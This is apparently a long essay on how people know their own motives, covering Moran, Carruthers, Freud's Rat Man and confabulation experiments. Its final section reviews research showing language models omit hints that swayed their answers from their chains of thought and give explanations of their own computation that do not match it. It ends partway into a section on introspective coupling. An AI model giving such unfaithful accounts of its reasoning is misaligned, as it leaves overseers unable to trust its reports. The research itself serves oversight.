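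Intentions work similarly. In an example of Anscombe's, a man pumping water unintentionally clicks out a rhythm with the handle. He has to notice the rhythm to know he is making it, but he doesn't need to watch himself to know that he is pumping water, because he has decided to do it. Moran says the man knows what he is doing in knowing his reasons for doing it. This is a better explanation of how people know their motives while they are acting than inner observation or the comparison with a cry.

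Moran's account doesn't cover sensations, since concluding that there is no reason to have a headache doesn't get rid of it. It is less clear whether the account covers hatred and resentment. Ana's resentment might or might not fade if she learned that Ben had recommended her for the job. Josep Corbi (2007) argues that much of what the account describes as a movement between deciding and observing oneself takes place within deliberation. In reply, Moran acknowledges that he said little about the passions in his book.

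Jane Heal objects that we are passive about many of our beliefs, because factors beyond our control form them. Moran agrees that few beliefs come from deliberation. When he looks round his kitchen, he can't help believing what he sees. But if someone told him that he was in an experiment and that what he seemed to see was unreal, he might stop believing his eyes. He needs to claim only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion because of the reasons for it. This seems right, but it limits how much authority his account can give first-person statements. If Ana's resentment would survive any discovery about Ben, her opinion of Ben is a poor guide to whether she resents him.

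People can also lose this kind of authority by checking up on themselves. Moran describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job. It comes up heads, which means taking it, but she wonders whether she really wants to and tosses again to make sure. If the first toss committed her, she doesn't need a second, and if it didn't, there is no reason to think the second will. Moran refers readers to the Rat Man for more examples, and Lanzer's train journey fits well. He said yes to the porter, then reopened the question at station after station. If someone in his compartment had asked whether he was going back for Lieutenant A., he could only have predicted what he would do, as any fellow passenger might.

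### Asking on Friday

When Paul asks Ana on Friday why she missed the party, she can no longer decide to stay at home. This is a serious problem for the commitment view, because most accounts people give of their own motives are about the past.

Moran distinguishes the justifying reasons a person considers when she acts from the explanatory reasons an observer looks for, such as Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful. He thinks the person acting must put the justifying reasons first.

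On Friday Paul wants to know what explains Ana's absence. If she answers by considering the reasons in favor of staying at home, she will cite the train, which was a good reason whether or not she acted on it. The method that gave her authority on Thursday would then produce a rationalization. Something like this may have happened when Lanzer correctly judged that moving the stone had been absurd and concluded that this was why he had put it back.

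Moran grants that people may relate to their own past beliefs much as an outside interpreter would. One reply on his behalf is that Ana remembers making up her mind, so she can know what she decided without deciding again. This reply fails if she went home on Thursday without ever deciding to. It works if she did decide and recalls it correctly, but she would then be speaking as a witness, and a witness can be wrong.

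Another reply is that when Ana gives the train as her reason, she takes responsibility for having acted on it. People do sometimes mean this, and Paul might learn from it what she will do before her next early train. But standing by a reason on Friday can't change what moved her on Thursday. Lanzer was much worse off. At 29, he couldn't discover whether he had, at five, wanted his father dead by considering whether the death would have been a good thing.

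### Reading oneself

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that people find out about themselves much as they find out about others. On this view, Ana knows more about herself than Paul does mainly because she is always there. If she notices that she goes quiet whenever someone mentions Ben, she can draw the same conclusion Paul would. Ryle didn't think every first-person remark was such a conclusion. As Feyaerts and Vanheule note, he compared some of them with expressions.

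Peter Carruthers proposed a psychological mechanism for this idea in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks human beings evolved a faculty for working out what other people think and want, and that we use the same faculty on ourselves. It has access to our behavior, circumstances, sensations, mental images and inner speech, but it has to infer our beliefs, decisions and motives from them. If Ana hears herself think "I'd better get some sleep", that silent sentence is evidence of a decision to stay at home, not the decision itself, just as it would be if she had said it aloud.

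On this account, we know our sensations more or less directly but always interpret our motives. We interpret them so quickly that we seem to just know them, and it would feel the same if we were wrong. Psychologists can test this by giving people misleading evidence about why they acted. The account also implies that people have rather little authority about their own motives. Ana has heard her own inner speech and Paul hasn't, but she may also have more interest in a flattering answer, and he remembers the two late nights.

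One objection is that someone lying still in a dark room can know what she has just decided, though she has no behaviour to interpret. Carruthers can say that she still has inner speech and mental images to interpret. Moran raises a more fundamental difficulty with an example from therapy. A man talks about his grandmother's death, and the therapist treats everything he says as a symptom from which she may infer his feelings, even his protest and his statement that he is unsure what he feels. If he begins to listen to his own words in the same way, he no longer says anything with conviction. His words then lose their value even as evidence, because that value depended on his meaning them. So even if the therapist stops taking his word about his grandmother, she must still take his word about some things.

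Carruthers could answer that we don't have to interpret our interpretations before relying on them. Ana's mind concludes that she wants to sleep, and she says so. This stops the regress, but it doesn't help with a related example. Someone who works out that it is quicker to avoid the tunnel already believes it, and it would be odd for her to wait for signs that she does. So self-interpretation is more convincing as an account of how people explain their past actions than of how they know what they think while they are reasoning.

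### A betrayal she can report but not avow

In another of Moran's examples, a patient in analysis weighs the evidence her analyst has pointed out and becomes thoroughly convinced that she feels betrayed by a parent who has died. But when she asks herself whether the parent betrayed her, she answers no, or that she can't say. She can attribute the feeling to herself, as the analyst does, but she can't avow it.

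The patient may be entirely right about what she feels, and more evidence would only make her more certain of it. But she can't reach the feeling by thinking about the person it concerns. If she learned that the parent had died trying to get home to her, she might agree that her sense of betrayal was groundless and add that she obviously still had it. Moran thinks this is why analysts distrust a merely intellectual acceptance of an interpretation and want the patient to work it through until it affects the rest of her mental life. He compares such acceptance to telling a guest, "I believe I hope you'll come," which would be no more welcoming if the speaker were quite certain of the hope.

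Moran argues that the analysand's inability to avow the feeling doesn't show that she lacks it, because her avowals are only one piece of evidence among many, and we would need a reason to let them outweigh the rest. He also rejects the philosopher Georges Rey's proposal that the attitudes people avow are distinct from the "central" ones that explain what they do, like the two stones called "jade". If these were two different kinds of attitude, the analysand could have one of each without any conflict, so the proposal would leave her conflict unexplained.

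Finkelstein draws the line between conscious and unconscious states in a similar place, but he doesn't require the patient to think her feeling justified. He holds that a state is conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to herself, and unconscious if she can't. Suppose Ana slams a drawer whenever she hears Ben's name. She may be expressing anger without knowing it. If her therapist persuades her that she must be angry, and she tells Paul, "Apparently I'm angry with Ben," what she says may be true, but she still expresses her anger by slamming the drawer and not by saying she is angry. Her anger becomes conscious when she can express it by saying "I'm furious with him."

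This account avoids the problem of Wittgenstein's unseen chair, because it doesn't require anything to be hidden from an inner eye. It also deals better with unreasonable feelings. Ana might say of Ben, "I'm furious with him, and he's done nothing wrong." She doesn't endorse her anger, but it would be strange to call it unconscious. She couldn't avow it by the strict test of transparency, because when she considers what Ben has done, she finds nothing to be angry about. Finkelstein's test therefore seems better for feelings, though it can be hard to apply. A listener has to tell from Ana's tone, her face and what she does next whether her words express anger or only mention it.

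### What changed in Lanzer

Lanzer first heard that he had hated his father as a conclusion from Freud's theory. He found it plausible but didn't believe it, so he lacked even the analysand's certainty about her feeling, which rests on evidence. He then spent weeks insulting Freud and rushing away from the sofa, and by the end, Freud says, he was convinced.

Lanzer had newly learned that he could be full of abuse for Freud, an older man he respected, and that he shrank from him as if from a blow. Carruthers would expect this to change Lanzer's mind, because we judge other people from the same kind of evidence. Someone observing Lanzer's behaviour might have drawn the same conclusion about his feelings towards Freud. Extending that conclusion to his father depended on Freud's idea of transference and on what Lanzer remembered of his father's temper.

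His relation to the feeling may have changed as well. While he repeated the insults in misery and insisted that he respected Freud, the insults were like Ana's drawer. If he later became able to say to Freud, "I'm angry with you," and to be angry in saying it, then on Finkelstein's account his anger had become conscious. *Containment and 'rational health'* (Harcourt, 2017) compares attitudes that pass the test of transparency to what psychoanalysts call contained states, roughly those a person can bear to think about, and attitudes that fail it to uncontained states, which he can't. Lanzer jumped up just as he reached something unbearable, which would fit that comparison.

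Lanzer might instead have become more willing to agree. He had spent weeks with Freud, who was sure of the answer, and suggestion could have produced the same conviction. Leslie argues that a psychoanalytic explanation can be true even though it depends on the patient's acceptance, and that standards developed within psychoanalytic practice can justify it. But Lanzer learned those standards from Freud, so his meeting them doesn't rule out suggestion.

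We can't choose between these possibilities with any confidence, because Freud reports the conviction in his own words and doesn't quote what Lanzer said when he reached it. "Then I must have hated him" would suggest that Lanzer was drawing a conclusion, while an outburst against his father, followed by some surprise, would suggest that he was expressing a feeling. Lanzer's relation to his anger at Freud probably did change, since in the scenes on the sofa he was visibly in the grip of a strong feeling and gradually became able to talk about it. There is much less evidence that the same happened with his anger at his father.

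An avowal of hatred by Lanzer in 1908 would have had authority only about what he felt then, not about the forgotten childhood wish that Freud's explanation depended on.

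## Experiments that compare people's stated reasons with known causes

Nobody knew for certain what had caused Lanzer's fears, so nobody could check his explanation or Freud's against the true cause. Psychologists avoid this problem by producing the cause themselves. They change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether people behave differently. Then they ask the people why they acted as they did. If the change made a difference and nobody mentions it, their accounts have left out at least one cause.

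A researcher could, for instance, test whether speeches put people off parties by telling a random half of the guests that there would be a speech. If far fewer of that half came than of the other half, the news must have kept some of them away, and she could ask those who stayed away for their reasons.

### Stockings, cords and electric shocks

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. It came about partly by accident, from a supposed consumer survey in which the researchers had tried and failed to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes. In one version, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned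 position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931, people overlooked a hint that had helped them solve a problem. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

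After persistent questioning, slightly under a third said that the moving cord had helped. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. This makes it doubtful that even the people who named the right hint remembered being helped by it. They may have picked whatever they had seen that seemed most likely to have helped.

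In a third experiment, which Nisbett had run with Stanley Schachter, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. The researchers expected them to blame the pill for these symptoms and so tolerate more shock, and they took four times as much current as the others. When an interviewer questioned one group of 12, only three said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. One typical participant thought he might have got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. When the interviewer then explained the theory, people typically found it very interesting and said it was probably true of many others, but denied that it was true of them.

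Lanzer had responded to Freud's theory in much the same way, finding it plausible but not believing it of himself. Unlike Freud, Nisbett and Schachter had a comparison group, so they could show that what they told participants about the pill had raised the amount of shock they took, whatever the participants thought. They could not show how it had done so. It might have worked without participants thinking about the pill, so one who insisted that he had never thought about it might have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the researchers' theory of the process could be wrong, but say that the participants still failed to mention something that mattered.

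### The same answers from people who were not there

These errors don't show that people lack special knowledge of their own minds, because Ana could sometimes be wrong about her motives and still judge them better than Paul does. Nisbett and Wilson's more important evidence comes from comparing participants with outsiders.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the application said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each of the five things had affected each judgment. A separate group, the observers, never saw the application and instead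 answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

The two groups gave very similar answers. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The readers' average answers correlated with the observers' at 0.89 for liking, 0.84 for sympathy, 0.99 for intelligence and 0.77 for flexibility. Only the answers about intelligence were accurate. The readers' reports on intelligence correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the observers' at 0.98. For liking, the readers' correlation with the real effects was −0.31, which means that their reports tended to run opposite to those effects.

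Ana and a stranger who knows only that she had an early train might both say that the train kept her at home. If so, Ana may have reached her answer the way the stranger did, by thinking about what usually keeps people at home. Her answer might be right, but it would then be no evidence that she has access to her own motives. The match between such answers therefore matters more than people's errors, because it casts doubt on the source of their correct answers too. Nisbett and Wilson think people mostly explain themselves with shared theories about what causes what. In their example, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't present.

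Matching correct answers are weaker evidence of a shared source than matching wrong ones, because people can get the same correct answer from different sources, but if they make the same mistake, they probably used the same source. The intelligence figures, though the highest of the four, are therefore the least useful for working out where the readers got their answers. Each correlation also compares averages for only five factors, and averages can agree closely even when individuals don't.

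### What a group can show about one person

In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised the related objection that Nisbett and Wilson had asked individuals what influenced them while knowing only what had influenced the group.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. The pair was meant to make them think of Tide, an American brand. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

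Suppose 100 students learn the word pair and 20 of them name Tide. About ten would have named it anyway, and those ten may be right that they thought of it because their mothers use it. If all 20 deny that the pair affected them, perhaps half are mistaken, and nobody can tell which ones. A student also can't compare her answer with the one she would have given after learning a different list. The researchers needed two groups to discover the effect, so it seems a little unfair to conclude that she doesn't know her own mind because she couldn't discover it alone.

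Smith and Miller also thought that Nisbett and his colleagues had used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

Other critics doubted that people had said what they believed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the findings don't survive once we consider what participants thought the experimenter wanted to hear, and that comparing them with observers doesn't separate the possible explanations. A shopper might suspect that position had swayed her and deny it because it sounds silly. Nisbett and Wilson admit this possibility. They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the number of errors they found doesn't tell us how often people are wrong in ordinary life. (They were poor at predicting which influences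 would work, which makes the selection less damaging than it sounds.)

The stocking experiment also fails at least one of the criteria that Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out for a good test of whether people are aware of an influence. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later ones. A shopper who did this, and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse, would often end up with the one on the right. She could then truthfully say that its place on the table had not attracted her. A better question would have been whether she had favoured the last pair she looked at.

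In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more general account of which self-reports to trust. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task or very soon afterwards, while it is still in short-term memory. If a researcher asks them *why* they did something, the answer may depend on things they never attended to, which they will have to infer. A shopper could probably say that she was feeling the third pair and thinking it a bit rough, but not what made her pay more attention to the fourth. Nisbett and Wilson would accept part of this, since they grant that people know their own sensations, plans and focus of attention far better than an observer does. They say only that this is knowledge of the content of people's minds and not of the processes that produce it.

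On this account, Paul would do better to ask Ana what she was thinking at five o'clock on Thursday than to ask why she stayed at home. Her answer might still be incomplete, but it would depend less on a theory of her own motives.

### A shovel for the chicken shed

The objection about groups doesn't apply when researchers know what caused one particular person's act. The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga came close to this in the 1970s, when he and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. To control his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of his brain. In such patients, a picture flashed briefly on the left side of a screen reaches only the right half of the brain, while a picture flashed on the right reaches only the left half, which usually controls speech.

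The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half of P.S.'s brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, presumably for the snow. But the left half, the one that could answer questions, had not seen the snow. When the researchers asked about his choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

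This is a clear case of *confabulation*, because P.S. gave a false explanation without realising that he was making it up. Unlike Bernheim's subjects after hypnosis, he was not puzzled by what he had done. He saw his hand on the shovel, knew about the claw, and found a sensible connection between them. One patient with a divided brain is weak evidence that everyone explains themselves like this, since he had lost a source of information that other people have. His answer shows what a person may do when he doesn't know why he acted, but not how often the rest of us are in that position.

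### Reasons for choosing the other face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to test whether people with undivided brains could be led to do the same. They showed 120 people 15 pairs each of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

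Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 per cent. Adding the cases where they said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. They missed switches between very different faces about as often as switches between similar ones, but they noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose.

People who missed a switch usually explained why they had preferred the face in their hand. Independent raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched rated these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the substitute had. In the researchers' illustration, a man who had chosen a blonde woman says he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph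 they were holding looked solemn.

Unlike the stockings and the detergent, the dark hair gives us an explanation that must be false, because a participant who chose the blonde can't have chosen her for her dark hair. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) therefore presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but nobody had turned into a programme of experiments. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. Vogel's thesis on the effect reports that people fail to spot false feedback even when told to look for it.

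It is less clear what the participants were wrong about. Some philosophers think the participants may have changed their minds. A man who believes he chose the dark-haired woman might look at her again, find that he now likes her hair, and truthfully say so. He would be mistaken only about having preferred her a moment earlier. The experimenters know that some of the stated reasons can't explain the original choice, but they don't know why anyone made it.

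Johansson and colleagues found that people's explanations of their real choices sounded much like their confabulated ones, so a listener can't rely on fluency or detail to tell whether someone is remembering why he chose. Paul should therefore be no more impressed if Ana gives him three good reasons for staying at home than if she gives him one. The similarity doesn't show that people also confabulate when they explain their real choices, a radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention. A man who remembers visiting Lisbon may describe it no more confidently than a man who only thinks he has been there.

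In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), a French group, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, suspected that participants knew more about their choices than the experimenter's question had brought out. They repeated the Swedish face-switching experiment with one change. For two of each participant's three switched faces, they asked for reasons in the usual way. For the third, they handed over the photograph face down and held an "elicitation interview". The interviewer helps participants return in memory to the moment of choosing, asks what they were seeing, hearing and feeling, and brings them back to that moment whenever they start to justify themselves or generalise. Participants detected the switch 80 per cent of the time after the interview, but without it they did about as badly as the Swedish participants.

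This is a large improvement, but the interview changed several things at once. Participants spent longer thinking about the face they had chosen and described it before they saw the substitute, so they had a better memory to compare it with when they turned the card over. Someone can also remember choosing the blonde without knowing why he chose her. The experiment therefore shows that careful questioning can stop people from explaining a choice they never made, but it is weaker evidence that they can then say what caused the choice they did make.

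An analyst might still learn from these interviewers, who asked people what they had experienced, whereas Freud told Lanzer what his motive had been.

### When people know what they weighed

In most of the experiments so far, researchers looked for influences that people would overlook. Adam Morris, a psychologist at Princeton, and his colleagues have recently studied how well people judge the influence of considerations presented to them.

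In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards participants said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. Someone who regularly picks the larger home even when it has the worse kitchen, for example, evidently gives more weight to size. The researchers then compared the two sets of weights for each person, which avoided the problem that Smith and Miller had raised.

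In two studies of homes, what people said correlated with what their choices revealed at an average of 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch a trailer for one of them, the average correlation was 0.57. Many participants had judged the homes by a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the correlations only slightly. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

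People were worse at describing how they had combined the features, for example whether they had added up graded scores or just counted the features on which each home was better. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their whole method correctly, while about 17 per cent would have done so by chance.

Morris and colleagues also ran a harder version of the observer test. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a general description. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made, and paid observers for accuracy. The participants still did better. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for participants and about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57 and about 0.32. So these participants weren't just repeating common beliefs about choosing a home, or inferring their reasons from choices that anyone could see.

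The participants may have been using some other private information. Someone who knows that small rooms have always depressed her could conclude that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of choosing homes or films gave more accurate reports, which counts against this, but they say they can't exclude it. Carruthers could add that a participant is still interpreting herself, but with better evidence than an observer has, because she has heard her own inner speech ("too much traffic"). For most purposes this dispute doesn't matter to Paul. If Ana's reports are more accurate than his guesses, he should give them more weight, however she arrives at them.

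The results are compatible with the stocking experiment, because Morris and colleagues put the nine features in a table, told people at the start to notice how they were choosing, and then asked about the same nine features. No one in the stocking experiment was given a list that included position. Most choices in life don't come with a table either, and the researchers expect people to do worse when the considerations are less explicit, or when they would rather not know what influenced them. Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food, found that only 12.9 per cent of 471 participants correctly named the feature that had mattered most, close to the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine. But he estimated which feature mattered most from 27 choices per person, whereas Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations had shown that they needed a large number. Some of Farber's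 participants may therefore have known their own priorities better than his estimates showed.

There is also some evidence that people notice more embarrassing influences. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, in which liking someone improves our opinion of their other qualities, and anchoring, in which a number we have just seen pulls our estimate towards it. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that the halo effect would disappear if people knew it was influencing them, and that people should be particularly blind to many kinds of anchoring. In the new studies, people's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its measured influence at between 0.3 and 0.45. A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it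 is too high for people who are simply blind to such effects.

Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, found something similar in vision, where few had expected it. Participants usually underestimated how many dots had appeared in a brief display, and correctly said that they had guessed too low. In two other experiments, people could tell to some extent on which trials an illusion had misled them, so they weren't relying only on a general belief about their eyesight.

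### Wrong about the cause, right about the reason

A shopper says she chose the last of four pairs of stockings, the one on the right, because it had a finer weave. The pairs were identical, but the last may have looked finer to her, and she may have chosen it for that reason. A false belief can still be a reason, as when Othello killed Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. If its position made the last pair look finer, the position was a cause of her choice and the weave was her reason. In that case, her explanation left out a cause but was right about her reason. Her only mistake was to say that position had no effect. This was not a claim about her reasons, because nobody thinks that being on the right makes stockings better.

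This holds even on Davidson's view that the reason someone acts on is a cause of the act, because he doesn't say it is the only cause. The position of the stockings and her belief about the weave could both have contributed.

The dark hair case is different because the photograph the participant pointed to showed no dark hair. If he means that he pointed to the blonde because of her dark hair, he is wrong about his reason too. P.S. was also wrong about his reason for pointing to the shovel, unless we accept Wittgenstein's radical remark that a person's reason may be nothing more than the one he gives when asked. On that view, the chicken shed was his reason, even though it had nothing to do with his pointing. It seems better to say that he gave a rather good justification afterwards and mistook it for an account of what he had done.

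To test someone's stated reason, researchers have to remove it and see whether people act differently; finding another cause isn't enough. Nisbett and Wilson did something like this with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They gave 152 students the passage with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86 per cent said it had increased the passage's emotional impact. But students whose copy lacked the description were about as moved, with ratings within a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

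That result is closer to evidence against people's accounts of what moved them, but it is an average, and the description might have moved some readers more and others less. A student could also be right that the crib upset her, if something else upset the students who didn't read about it instead.

### An unnoticed cause and a repressed wish

Freud's argument depended on people being able to be sincerely wrong about why they act. These experiments show that people are wrong in this way in some circumstances, and that they may still explain themselves fluently. Lanzer's sincerity therefore does not prove that he was right about the stone in the road.

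But the experiments give no support to Freud's account of why people make such mistakes. The position of a pair of stockings is not a wish that shoppers would have reason to repress. Nisbett and Wilson chose mostly trivial influences so that people would have little pride at stake in admitting or denying them, and people were still wrong. Nisbett and Wilson explain the errors by what people notice and find plausible. Lanzer said that he put the stone back because the precaution was absurd. He may have given that reason simply because it is the sort people give for undoing something, without hiding any hostility from himself.

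P.S. comes closer to Freud's picture. One half of his brain apparently chose the shovel for a good reason, and the half that spoke didn't know that reason. But surgery had separated the two halves, whereas Freud had to show that a wish can become just as inaccessible because the person finds it unbearable. One could look for evidence of this by comparing influences that are equally easy to notice but differ in how painful they are to admit. If people missed the painful ones more often, and weren't merely keeping quiet about them, Freud's explanation would gain some support. The researchers would still have to show that people had kept the painful influences out of mind, and had not just paid them less attention.

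The observer experiment also raises a difficulty for the analyst. The observers made much the same mistakes as the readers of the job application because both groups relied on the same beliefs about what influences people. Freud had a theory about what moves people, and he taught it to Lanzer. If Lanzer used that theory to arrive at Freud's explanation of him, their agreement is no better evidence than the agreement between the readers and the observers.

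## Whether language models' stated reasons report what drove their outputs

Researchers can check a language model's explanation of its answer in ways that nobody could have checked Lanzer's. A language model is a program that produces text a piece at a time, using billions of numerical weights that its developers set by training it on a large amount of writing. Researchers can give it the same question twice, leaving out one sentence the second time, and the first run leaves no memory that could affect the second. If they have the weights, they can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer and the explanation.

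Suppose a model is given a chemistry question with four possible answers and an added line, "Hint: B". It answers B and explains its choice with some chemistry, never mentioning the hint. When the hint is removed, it answers C, so the hint changed its answer. The detergent experiment could show such an effect only across a group. With a model, researchers can make the comparison for a single answer, and can often read off the exact probability the model gave each option with and without the hint.

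The comparison is imperfect because, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and removing even a comma can change an answer. Researchers can partly control for this by repeating each run and testing changes that shouldn't matter. If deleting a comma changes the answer as often as deleting the hint does, the hint has no special importance.

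### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer. An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have affected that answer. It may describe how the model reached the answer, or it may be a justification produced afterward.

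Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not have produced the answer. The hint may already have tipped the model towards B, and the chemistry may have played no part in the choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself can change how accurately it answers, so it may not behave as it would have if nobody had asked.

### Hints that went unmentioned

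In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions to push models towards particular answers. The models' answers followed the cues, but their chains of thought didn't mention them. As in the stocking experiment, an explanation that omits an influence can still state the reasons correctly. This would be the case if the cue biased the reasoning and the reasoning then led to the answer.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar test in 2025 on newer models trained to write long chains of thought. Its researchers put hints in questions and found that models which used a hint often didn't mention it.

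Another Anthropic study from that year found a plainer mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation. When researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn at school, but they had traced its internal steps and found that it computed the sum differently. The explanation was a valid justification for the answer. Presumably, the model had learned it from people's descriptions of how they add, and repeated it instead of reporting its own process.

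In 2026 researchers went beyond counting the influences that models left out of their stated reasons. They trained models to report what had influenced them, and looked inside the models for a connection between these reports and the influences they described.

### A right answer from the wrong source

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish faithful explanations from grounded ones. A model's explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model does, and *grounded* if the model gives it because of the process it describes. They call a report "introspection" only if it is both. A stranger who guesses that Ana stayed at home because of her train may be right, even though nothing about her evening led him to say so. A model trained on many human explanations can easily be right about itself in the same way.

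The researchers created preferences that a model couldn't guess from common sense. They used 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chose between washing machines. The researchers gave each character random weights for five features, such as noise and price. They trained models from the Qwen3 family to choose as the characters would, without telling them the weights. Then, in a fresh conversation, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature and compared its answer with the weights they had inferred from its choices. Morris and colleagues had done much the same with people choosing homes.

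The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated with its choices at about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models also learned to choose well but didn't learn to report accurately. Two of them tended to report the opposite of what they chose, which the researchers can't explain.

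All but the smallest model had done better than chance before this training. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the models' choices and their reports. If so, those early reports were accurate for the same reason as some of the observers' answers in the job-application experiment, and are no better evidence of self-knowledge.

A model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one before. In the accurate version of the 32-billion-parameter model, what it had learned about the characters mattered five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate version. Perhaps the parts of the model that put preferences into words can use only information from earlier layers. The researchers tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that gave inaccurate reports when they trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained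 only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They then tried to tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. They built 32 pairs of small add-ons called adapters. The two adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was attached to the 3,000-step version of the model and the other to the 1,000-step version. Both made good choices, but only the first reported them accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other task. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to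 recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This test improves on comparing a model's words with its behaviour, because it would still work if the report were in a language nobody could read. It doesn't yet work on an individual model, since the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". Every accurate reporter was based on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions may account for part of the gap in scores.

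The test is also limited as evidence about decisions, because the model gave its report in a conversation in which it had chosen nothing. It wasn't recalling why it had picked a particular washing machine. The best explanation of the result is that one stored preference produces both the choices and the report, much as the second throw and the words of the woman with the snowball would express the same intention. The result is good evidence that the report isn't a guess, but the model could still be wrong about how it uses the preference when it chooses.

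### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Lanzer may have recognised his motives in Freud's theory, or he may only have learned to repeat it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these possibilities in a model by teaching it explanations that were slightly out of date.

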